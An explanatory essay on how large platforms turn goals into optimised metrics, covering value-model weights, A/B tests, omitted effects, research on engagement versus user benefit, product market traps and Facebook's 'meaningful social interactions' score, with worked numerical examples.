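# What large platforms optimise: engagement, dispatch and ad-relevance metrics, and what they leave out

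## How a platform turns a goal into a number

Large online platforms leave many small decisions to software. Facebook's software picks the next post in a user's feed, Uber's picks the driver for a trip, and Google's picks the advertisement above a list of search results. In each case the software assigns numbers to the options and chooses the option, or combination of options, with the best total. The quantity the software maximises or minimises is its *objective*.

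A company's goals are vague and slow to show results. Managers may care about advertising revenue, about keeping users for years, and perhaps about civic life. These goals don't help a computer choose what to show one person at one moment, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Nobody can trace next year's revenue back to a single post. But the platform does record whether the user liked, commented on, shared or lingered over each post. It uses these actions, called *engagement*, as a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for something it cannot measure.

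Early recommender systems, the programs that select and order items for each user, relied on users' ratings. In the 1990s GroupLens, one of the earliest, helped readers sort through the many posts on the discussion network Usenet, using ratings they gave with a single keystroke. Netflix at first used star ratings. But most people would not rate most things, so designers turned to what people did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. The Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* traces this shift and notes that by the mid-2000s Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history.

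### One feed request

When a user opens a social media app, the platform first chooses which posts to consider. There may be billions, so a quick, rough pass cuts them to a few hundred candidates. According to X's (2026) description of the code behind its "For You" feed, the candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. X then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or containing muted words.

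A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining post. It bases these estimates on how similar users treated similar posts, using past behaviour as the main evidence of similarity. X's model produces fifteen probabilities per post, including those of a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read, a block and a report to moderators. Most such probabilities are small. In 2023 Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

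A formula then combines the predictions for each post into one score, and the software sorts the posts by score before making a final adjustment to the order. X's model scores each post independently, so a user who likes one author's posts could receive a feed with little else in it. X therefore lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls this last step re-ranking. It notes that platforms may also consider re-ranking important for engagement, since a monotonous feed can hold people's attention at first but drive them away later.

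### The value model

The formula that produces the score is the *value model*. In its common form it is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability or amount)

The weights set how much each action counts. A positive weight moves a post up when the user seems likely to take that action, and a negative weight, like those X gives to blocks and reports, moves it down.

A real instance reached the public in 2021, when a TikTok employee leaked an internal document that explained the feed to less technical staff. Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described it in the New York Times, and TikTok confirmed that it was authentic. Gizmodo reproduced the equation, which in slightly tidier notation runs:

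score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the symbols. The article *What Makes TikTok Tick* offers the natural interpretation, that P and E are predictions and V is the value TikTok places on each action. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) accordingly writes the V terms as weights. Playtime is an amount, not a probability, so its weight applies to each predicted second. At a weight of 0.01, thirty predicted seconds add 0.3 to the score, as much as a 30% chance of a like at a weight of 1.

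The document listed four goals for the algorithm: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. All four terms of the equation concern what the viewer does with the video. Neither the creator nor the viewer's longer-term interest has its own term, though TikTok's staff described the equation as "highly simplified" and the working version may well contain more terms. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the approach "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" in an email quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021).

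Two example posts show how much the weights matter. The probabilities are invented, and are larger than real ones to keep the arithmetic readable. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, and Post B is a complaint about cyclists in a neighbourhood group. The user will probably like the photograph if they react at all, and is more likely to argue with the complaint. A like always has a weight of 1, and only the weight on comments changes.

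| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with comment weight 2 | Score with comment weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 |

The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both columns, but the photograph ranks first at a comment weight of 2 and the complaint ranks first at 5. The order flips at exactly 2.5. The platform could also add a term for hiding a post, with a weight of −10. If it predicts a 0.1% chance that the user hides the photograph and a 2% chance that they hide the complaint, then at a comment weight of 5 the photograph scores 0.29 and the complaint 0.25, so the photograph ranks first again.

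### Who chooses the weights, and how

Employees typically set the weights by hand, based on experiments, user surveys and their own judgement, according to Milli and colleagues. Twitter's documentation, quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, describes one method. Because some actions are much rarer than others, the company first set the weights so that each action contributed about equally to the average score, then adjusted them "to optimize for platform metrics". In 2023 Twitter kept its weights in a separate file because staff changed them so often, as Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian-language *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026. The commentator Peter Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*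 that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December.

Milli and colleagues model how a platform should weight users' actions if it aims to serve the user, with two producers competing for one user's attention. They call an action *value-faithful* to the extent that the user is more likely to take it on an item they would value on reflection than on one they would value less. A like is more value-faithful than a click, because people often click on things that disappoint them. But value-faithful actions can be rare, and a model trained on few examples predicts them badly. If producers don't try to game the ranking, the best weight for each action is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction. A platform that aimed only to serve its users would therefore still give some weight to clicks.

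In practice, companies rely more on what Twitter's documentation calls "platform metrics" than on any such theorem. Senior managers pick a target metric for the whole company. In TikTok's document, the "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users, and the feed pursued it by optimising for retention (whether a user comes back) and time spent. Each product team then has its own quarterly or annual numerical targets, and Moehring and colleagues point out that pay and recognition may depend on reaching them. The software maximises the score on every request, while employees keep changing the formula for the score to raise the target metric.

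Teams do this with an *A/B test*. To try a comment weight of 5, a team might give the new feed to a random 1% of users, leave another random 1% on the old feed, and compare the two groups after two weeks. Because users were assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the weight. If the target metric has risen, the team has a case for launching the change to everyone. A large platform may run thousands or tens of thousands of these experiments a year.

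Teams also watch *guardrail metrics*, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if it improves the target. A team might, for example, refuse to launch any change that raises user reports of harassment by more than 1%. It matters a good deal which measure is the target and which is the guardrail. In early 2021 Facebook trained models on survey answers to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world", and used them to rank such posts lower. The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker one. Narayanan, who recounts the episode, treats it as an example of the harms of engagement optimisation. In effect, Facebook used app openings as the guardrail and would not breach it to improve what people saw.

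Tests that last days or weeks miss effects that take longer to appear. Facebook learned from an unusually long test that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year; a two-week test would have made the extra notifications look like a success. Companies don't run every test that long because launches would have to wait a year for results, and investors look at usage every quarter. A change that makes people more satisfied in the long run can also look like a failure early on, because minutes of use fall before the satisfaction shows. But without a controlled test, nobody can tell which of the many changes made over six months caused a user to leave. As a partial remedy, Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms exempt a random group of users from nearly all design changes for at least twelve months and publish how that group compares with everyone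 else. Some companies already keep such *holdout groups* but seldom publish the results.

### Dispatch and advertising

*Dispatch*, the automatic assignment of trips or orders to drivers or couriers, follows the same pattern. The candidates are pairs of a request and a nearby driver. For each pair, the platform predicts how long the driver will take to arrive, and perhaps whether the driver will accept and whether the customer will cancel. It then picks the set of pairs that minimises total waiting time or maximises completed trips or income, depending on the company. A driver who takes one passenger is not free for another, so the software has to choose many pairs together, whereas a feed can sort a list. The parties are the customer, the driver, the platform and, in food delivery, the restaurant.

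In advertising, the platform chooses among advertisements whose buyers want to reach a particular user, and predicts the chance that the user will click or buy. The parties are the advertiser, the user, the platform and, when the advertisement appears on another website, that site's publisher. A simple auction multiplies the predicted chance by the advertiser's bid. A bid of $2 per click with a 1% chance of a click is worth two cents to the platform, and a bid of 50 cents with a 5% chance is worth two and a half cents, so the lower bidder wins. Many platforms also add an estimate of the advertisement's quality. Narayanan attributes the once-familiar pictures of earwax and toenail fungus to this arithmetic. Click rates are so low that an image counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the calculation leaves out the disgust of the others.

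### Two kinds of evidence about what people want

Economists distinguish *revealed preference*, what a person's behaviour suggests they want, from *stated preference*, what the person says they want when asked. Clicks and minutes watched are evidence of revealed preference, while survey answers are evidence of stated preference. Moehring and colleagues, however, list purchases and upvotes among their examples of stated preference, whereas an economist would call a purchase a textbook case of revealed preference.

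In practice, platforms rely mostly on behavioural data because they have far more of it than explicit feedback. YouTube's engineers gave this reason in 2016 for training their model on completed views instead of thumbs or surveys. Platforms also follow a principle that Narayanan paraphrases as "the algorithm knows best": if users really wanted something different, they would act differently, and the model would adjust without an engineer deciding for them.

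A platform can also include stated preferences in its value model. It surveys a small sample of users, for instance on whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and adds the predicted answer to the sum with its own weight. But few users answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Even fewer use settings that let them say directly what they want. At a 2020 Partnership on AI workshop, people who ran recommender systems reported that only 1 or 2% of their users ever used these controls.

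### What the number can omit

An *omitted term* is an effect that matters to someone but is not part of the objective. It may fall on the user later, on another party to the transaction, or on outsiders.

When a user watches until two in the morning, the score includes the several hours of playtime but not the user's tiredness the next day. It also leaves out the user's slow realisation, after half a year, that an entertaining app has brought no lasting benefit. A platform can find effects like these if it tests for long enough and asks people how they feel about their use.

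On a social feed, the other parties are mainly the people who make the posts. If one video is 10% more engaging than another by the same creator, recommendations can compound the gap until the more engaging video has a hundred times the audience. Narayanan describes how creators put out more and lower-quality work to steady their incomes. In dispatch, the equivalent might be drivers' unpaid travel time to pickups. Running an A/B test for longer does not reveal these effects if the test counts only what viewers or passengers do. The platform would have to measure the effects on creators and drivers as well, which it often could, since it holds records of their audiences and earnings.

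Effects on outsiders are harder to measure because many of them have no account and leave no data. Outsiders include the pedestrian in the path of a hurried courier and anyone who relies on journalism or science. In Narayanan's view, these institutions lose their own standards of quality when reach depends on engagement. An A/B test is also reliable only if what happens to one group of users does not affect the other. If a new ranking formula damages public debate, it does so for users who kept the old feed too, so comparing the two groups shows no difference.

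## Why behaviour can mislead a platform about what people want

The principle that "the algorithm knows best" rests on revealed preference, and there are good reasons to rely on it. Behaviour is plentiful and hard to fake, since watching documentaries for an hour means giving up that hour, whereas anyone can say they prefer them. Survey respondents may also describe the habits they think they ought to have, while people who scroll alone have no interviewer to please.

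This defence is stronger for some kinds of behaviour than others. Renewing a subscription costs money and returning every day for a year takes time, but a click takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence even by the defence's own standard. Even behaviour that takes money or time shows only that a person preferred one option to the others available at that moment. They may have regretted the choice afterwards or been unhappy with all the options they had.

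### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it. A platform that measures only consumption can't distinguish these two cases. In the paper's model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, so whatever goes wrong comes from misreading behaviour, not from the pursuit of profit.

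The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 2 is reflective: it looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *value*, v̄: the average benefit of an item to system 2 while it is still interested;
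- *span*, q: the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants more;
- *moreishness*, p: the probability that an item appeals to system 1;
- the *outside option*, W: what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

A session then has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v̄ − W per item. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. Adding the phases gives the user's expected benefit, E[S], and the expected session length, E[T]:

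E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative number, system 2 never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

The platform observes T but not S. Suppose W is 1 and a team compares its current feed with three alternatives. The numbers are invented.

| Feed | Value v̄ | Span q | Moreishness p | Session length (items) | Benefit to user |
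|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| More moreish | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 2.0 | 0.923 | 0.5 | 14 | 12 |
| Padded | 1.3 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 21 | 5 |

The more moreish feed's items are less valuable than the current feed's, but its sessions are 27% longer, so it wins an A/B test that targets session length. The user's benefit falls by more than half. The feed that stays interesting for longer produces sessions of the same length as the more moreish feed but raises the benefit to 12, so the team can't tell the harmful change from the helpful one by session length alone.

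The padded feed is no more moreish than the current feed, but it lengthens sessions because the user needs more items to get what they came for, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions gives the user less than the best available feed would, it must either be more moreish than the best feed, or have a longer span and a lower value.

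If the team keeps increasing the second feed's moreishness, sessions lengthen towards 18 items while the benefit shrinks to nothing. Just past that point, at a moreishness of 8/9, the user stops opening the app. The team would see engagement rise in test after test and then collapse. The paper compares this to heavy users who suddenly announce they are deleting their accounts.

Moreishness is not always harmful. Gripping items can also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. Engagement is also a good proxy for benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. The paper gives a bound on the user's loss in that case. Suppose that moreishness never exceeds 0.1, that value stays within 0.05 of 2, and that sessions on the best feed average ten items. If the platform maximised session length, the user would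 lose at most about 1.2 units of benefit, out of roughly 10.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that could help a platform work out which situation it is in. Surveys are too scarce to guide every ranking decision, but a platform could use them to judge how far to trust its behavioural data. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the example, users of the more moreish feed wanted ten items and consumed fourteen. Such regret can help to diagnose the problem, but it is a poor target for optimisation because people who never open the app have none.

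Some behavioural data can also help, particularly how many people visit and how often. By the formula above, a user with better things to do, whose outside option is 1.5 instead of 1, would open the current feed but not the more moreish one. A team that averaged session length over active users only would miss the loss of this user.

Users' responses to interface changes provide further clues. A prompt to take a break should make little difference to someone who is still interested, but it gives someone scrolling on impulse a chance to leave. If many users leave at the prompt, the feed is probably moreish. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if switching it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

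The model is deliberately simple. Every item comes from the same fixed distribution, and using the app today doesn't form a habit that changes what the user wants tomorrow. The model also assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the person's real ones, so it can't be used to test whether they are. A defender of revealed preference could object that someone who reads gossip every night and says they would rather read history may enjoy gossip and be embarrassed about it.

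### Combining better and worse signals

Platforms record many signals besides session length. Milli and colleagues derived a rule for combining them that sets each signal's weight in proportion to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction. The most value-faithful signal therefore may not get the largest weight if its prediction has high variance.

Suppose a user is 30 percentage points more likely to like the better of two items than the worse one, but only 10 points more likely to click on it. Likes are then three times as value-faithful as clicks. Suppose also that the predictions of likes have a variance of 0.06 and those of clicks a variance of 0.01. The rule gives likes a weight of 0.3/0.06 = 5 and clicks a weight of 0.1/0.01 = 10, so clicks count twice as much. In the model, ranking by this weighted mixture puts the better item first 87% of the time, compared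 with 81% for likes alone and 76% for clicks alone.

Producers can try to raise the numbers without improving their work, for instance with a misleading headline. Even behaviour that users would find hard to fake may be easy for a producer to provoke. Milli and colleagues call an action *strategy-robust* to the extent that producers find it hard to manipulate. In their model, each producer chooses how much effort to put into inflating each action, and weighs that effort against a better chance of ranking first.

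At equilibrium both producers make the same effort and raise their scores by the same amount, so the ranking is the same as if neither had made any effort. The best weights for the user therefore don't depend on strategy-robustness, meaning how hard each action is to manipulate. The producers are worse off, because they spend effort only to keep up with each other. The best weights for producers therefore favour actions that are hard to manipulate, and can differ a great deal from the best weights for the user.

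Producers waste the most effort on manipulating rankings when a platform's predictions are moderately accurate. Manipulation hardly helps when predictions are very noisy, because the ranking is then close to random. When they are very accurate, the better item is usually so far ahead that a little manipulation changes nothing. A platform that makes very noisy predictions more accurate can therefore leave producers worse off.

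The finding that gaming doesn't hurt users depends on the strong assumptions that the two producers are equally good at manipulation and that their effort leaves the item itself unchanged. The paper acknowledges that the result would fail if effort improved quality. It should also fail if effort made the work worse, as when a newspaper replaces careful reporting with provocation because provocation attracts comments. Both producers could still tie, but the user would get a worse item whichever one ranked first.

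Milli and colleagues also tested their rule on data on 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They used links from 2017 with at least 100,000 views in a month, and ranked each month's links with weights estimated from the month before. Since they had no direct measure of value, they treated a "love" reaction as a sign that the user valued the link, and scored the five other reactions by how closely they correlated with "love". They compared their own weights with weights based on value-faithfulness alone and with Facebook's, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes.

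The paper's own weights produced the most user value by this measure. The top links also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from better-quality websites. The rule was not designed to produce either improvement, so they are more persuasive than the gain in "value", which was calculated from the same reactions used for ranking. But the test only re-ranked old links. It gave every user the same ranking, and publishers had no chance to respond to the new weights.

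### Optimising an incomplete list

Better weights can't make up for something the formula leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to the missing things as a system optimises the rest ever harder. In the paper's model, a designer cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but can include only J of them in the objective, where J is smaller than L. The attributes share a constraint, such as the user's limited attention, so past a certain point more of one means less of another.

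Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes revenue and engagement quality because they are easier to measure, and omits the other two. The table follows one possible path, with invented values and a floor of zero for each attribute. It starts from a chronological or random ranking, which they assume is good for diversity and well-being.

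| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the optimisation helps, because the platform has plenty of diversity and well-being and gains a lot of revenue and engagement quality by giving up some of each. After the midway point, the losses outweigh the gains. The last step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers the true value by nearly 12%. A team that watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout and have no reason to stop halfway.

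The first theorem is that whenever the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The system would then score higher on the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

An attribute's minimum may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Also, for any level of true value, the set of achievable states that reach it must be closed and bounded (*compact*). Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

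This second condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. It is enough for the benefit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, to shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. The proof also assumes that true value and resource use are each sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and that an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of the resource. If returns never diminished, and the platform could always exchange a unit of well-being for an equally valuable unit of revenue, it could keep doing so without any loss of true value.

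The result can also fail when a system cannot lower one omitted attribute without affecting others. In the model, an optimiser can lower well-being while everything else stays the same or improves. On a real platform, people who feel worse may leave, which would reduce engagement. Optimising for engagement would then protect well-being to some extent, though how much is an empirical question. The protection is likely to be weakest for people who don't use the platform, because they have no clicks to withdraw.

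One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to hold the omitted attributes fixed while the system improves the rest, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. A guardrail metric does something similar for an effect the company can measure, but the company can't set a guardrail for an effect it hasn't thought of.

The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current state. This guarantees an improvement only if the system changes the state slowly relative to the revisions and, whenever it lowers an omitted attribute, uses the resources this frees. Without the second condition, the only safe choice against the worst possible system is to switch it off immediately. Social media companies constantly revise their formulas, but a team that adjusts the weights to raise daily active users is pursuing the same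 target more effectively. The remedy requires someone to notice that diversity or well-being has fallen and add it to the objective.

### A product that many users would pay to be without

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people open an app only when they expect to gain from it. An experiment on TikTok and Instagram suggests that people can open an app every day without making a mistake and still be worse off because it exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 1,000 students at American colleges and asked them three questions with real money at stake, about TikTok in July 2023 and about Instagram in August and September.

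The researchers first asked students the standard question of how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as before. To encourage honest answers, they explained that they would later draw the amount for some offers at random, and would make an offer only to a student whose answers implied they would accept it. A student who asked for too much might therefore miss a payment they would have accepted, or might have to deactivate for less than four weeks of access was worth to them if they asked for too little.

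Next they asked how much students would need if everyone else taking part at their university was also being offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked about a collective deactivation, in which all the participating students, including the respondent, would leave the platform for four weeks. Students could ask to be paid for this or offer to pay for it. The researchers promised to carry it out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at the university.

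| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users' average valuation | Instagram users' average valuation |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves, others stay | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| The user leaves, others have offers to leave | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participating students leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

On the standard question, 92% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users placed a positive value on their account, but on the collective question, 60% and 46% respectively placed a negative value on the platform. In an interview for Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can’t* (2023), Bursztyn suggested that using social media may be painful but "less painful than being the one who's not using it".

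The reversal makes sense if we separate two comparisons. Let u(1, X) be a student's well-being when they and a share X of other people use the app, and u(0, X) their well-being when the same share uses it but they don't. Both apps are free, so there is no price to subtract.

individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

product-market surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

The standard question measures the individual surplus, which is the app's value to a user compared with being left out while others use it. The collective question measures the product-market surplus, which is the app's value to a user compared with a world without it. A person is in a *product market trap* when the individual surplus is positive and the product-market surplus is negative. For the average TikTok user, these are $55 and −$24. The $79 difference is roughly what it would cost that user to stay off TikTok for four weeks while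 everybody else on campus was on it, compared with nobody being on it.

Individual behaviour can't reveal the trap, because each person chooses given what everyone else is doing. For someone in this position, using TikTok is the better choice, even if they have no trouble with self-control. Most survey questions don't reveal the trap either. A user can truthfully answer that a post was worth their time, or that they would miss the app, and still wish that it did not exist. An ordinary A/B test also misses it, because the test changes the feed for some users but leaves the platform in place for all of them. Only a question about everyone's use at once can reveal the trap.

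Engagement data could push a platform in the wrong direction. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who stay away. Their examples are TikTok, which hides video comments from people without an account, and X, which hides full threads. If such a feature brings in users, it counts as a success on a metric based on active users, but the data doesn't include the cost to those who still stay away. In the experiment, 83% of the students who didn't use TikTok and 56% of those who didn't use Instagram were willing to pay something for the collective deactivation.

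Several checks support the result. Dislike of large technology companies, or of people staring at their phones, could have produced the same answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation and map apps. Students placed a clearly positive value on those even when everyone would lose them together. Students may also have doubted that the collective deactivation would happen. On average they put its chance at about 45% for Instagram, but those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. When the researchers asked users who wished the platform away why they still used it, fear of missing out was the most common main reason, given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

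The second row of the table is harder to explain by fear of being left out alone. Offering everyone else money to leave should have removed much of that fear, and with it much of the reason to stay, yet students still wanted nearly $40 to leave. They may have expected many classmates to refuse the money. Bursztyn and colleagues also suggest that some people like having access to something that others lack. The students' fears may also be exaggerated, since the experiment measured what they expected to suffer by leaving, not what they would actually have suffered.

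The sample also limits what one can conclude. College students are unusually heavy users with dense social circles, and the authors think older adults may worry less about missing out. Four weeks without an app on one campus is also very different from the app disappearing altogether. Some of the authors have founded a company, Nomo, which encourages groups of people to take time away from social media together, so they may have a commercial interest in the finding.

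The researchers also asked the students, with no money involved, whether they would prefer to live in a world without each platform. Among users, 57% said yes for Instagram and 33% for TikTok. Students who said yes also tended to offer more for the collective deactivation, which suggests that the survey answers reflect a real preference. But the paid choices suggest that TikTok is the platform its users would rather be without, while the survey answers suggest Instagram. Part of the difference may come from what was asked, since the paid choices concerned four weeks without the platform on campus and the survey concerned a world without it.

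## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its main feed, the News Feed, to favour conversations between friends and relatives over videos and articles from publishers. It told users the change was for their benefit. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, told CNN that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform" and undervaluing their meaningful interactions with others (Metz, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*). The company called its new measure *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI.

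Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to the US authorities in 2021. Many are notes that employees wrote for one another, so they may record one data scientist's alarm rather than a finding of the company. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of the company's integrity staff, who work to limit harmful content, warned that Facebook's "posting culture" makes these notes easy to misread.

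### Two reasons for the change

Facebook publicly justified the change with research. In December 2017, two of its own researchers, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), asked in *Hard Questions* whether time on social media is bad for people. Morris (2017), in *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health*, summarised their answer as being that passive consumption can harm mood and mental health, while interacting with others, especially close friends, can improve well-being. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave this as his reason for the change a month later and presented it as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but thought that time would be more valuable and the business would gain in the long run. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed*, described the aim as less "consuming media in isolation".

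Inside the company, employees discussed another reason. In their Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz report that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. People had been posting less about their own lives for years. Employees feared that users might eventually leave. They never worked out why the numbers had fallen, but concluded that the growing share of video and other professional content was probably part of the cause. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and then gave the business reason: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

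Facebook could honestly hold both reasons. If talking to friends makes people happier and also keeps them posting, the same change serves users and the company. The two reasons conflict only when a feed that draws more comments makes people less happy, or when a feed with less video drives them away, and Facebook soon faced both situations.

### How the score worked

Facebook's staff had just over a month to decide how much each action should count. According to the internal note that Metz describes, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting. Jenna Burrell, research director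 at the nonprofit Data & Society, observed that the note mentions no survey questions about the content of the posts or comments. The questions it describes were about feedback between friends rather than what people wanted to see in their feeds.

The resulting points, for the first half of 2018, included:

- a like: 1 point;
- an emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text: 5 points;
- a "significant" comment, message or reshare: 30 points.

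"Significant" meant about five words or more or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The sum of the points over real interactions gave teams a metric to compare in A/B tests. The points also served as the weights in the feed's value model. In Narayanan's reconstruction for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a post's score was the usual weighted sum of predictions, multiplied by closeness.

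The closeness multiplier is some evidence that Facebook was sincere about its stated aim. A model that predicts engagement can learn how much a user responds to friends, so Facebook would not need to adjust for friendship by hand if it wanted only engagement. Narayanan reads the multiplier as a deliberate preference for friends and family, even if it somewhat reduces short-term engagement.

Suppose Facebook is ranking two posts for one user. The first is a friend's photograph of a new baby. The second is a complaint about a school closure, posted by another member of a group the user belongs to. Suppose also that a friend's post keeps its full score. The probabilities are invented.

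| | Points | Baby photo: chance | Baby photo: score | Complaint: chance | Complaint: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Total before closeness | | | 1.40 | | 3.44 |
| Closeness multiplier | | | × 1 | | × 0.5 |
| Final score | | | 1.40 | | 1.72 |

The user is far more likely to respond to the photograph, yet the complaint ranks first. If a complete stranger had written the complaint, the multiplier of 0.3 would have cut its score to 1.03 and put the photograph on top. The multiplier lowers the scores of strangers' posts, but a large enough chance of an argument can outweigh it. The formula also doesn't distinguish between kinds of comment, so five words of congratulation and five words of abuse both earn 30 points.

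Another component, *downstream MSI*, raised a post in the feed if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it further as it passed along a chain of reshares. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the user reshares the complaint, and that each reshare would draw an average of two significant comments from other people. If Facebook counted those comments at full value, they would add 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points and bring the complaint to 2.92, more than twice the photograph's score. A user could therefore see a post near the top of the feed largely because other people were likely to react to it later.

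Facebook's own survey gave little support for rewarding reshares so heavily. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

### What happened to the feed

*People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Fortune, 2018) says that Facebook reported on 31 January 2018, less than three weeks after the announcement, that changes to the feed had reduced time on the platform by roughly 5%. That figure can reflect only the earliest changes. Hagey and Horwitz later wrote that time on the platform declined as predicted, but a November 2019 research note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose during 2018. Both could be right if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, or if time fell early and then recovered.

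The accounts agree that MSI helped the business. In tests run in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. The 2019 note also lists a gain in revenue. Some users benefited too, because they found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, and it was also more trustworthy. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

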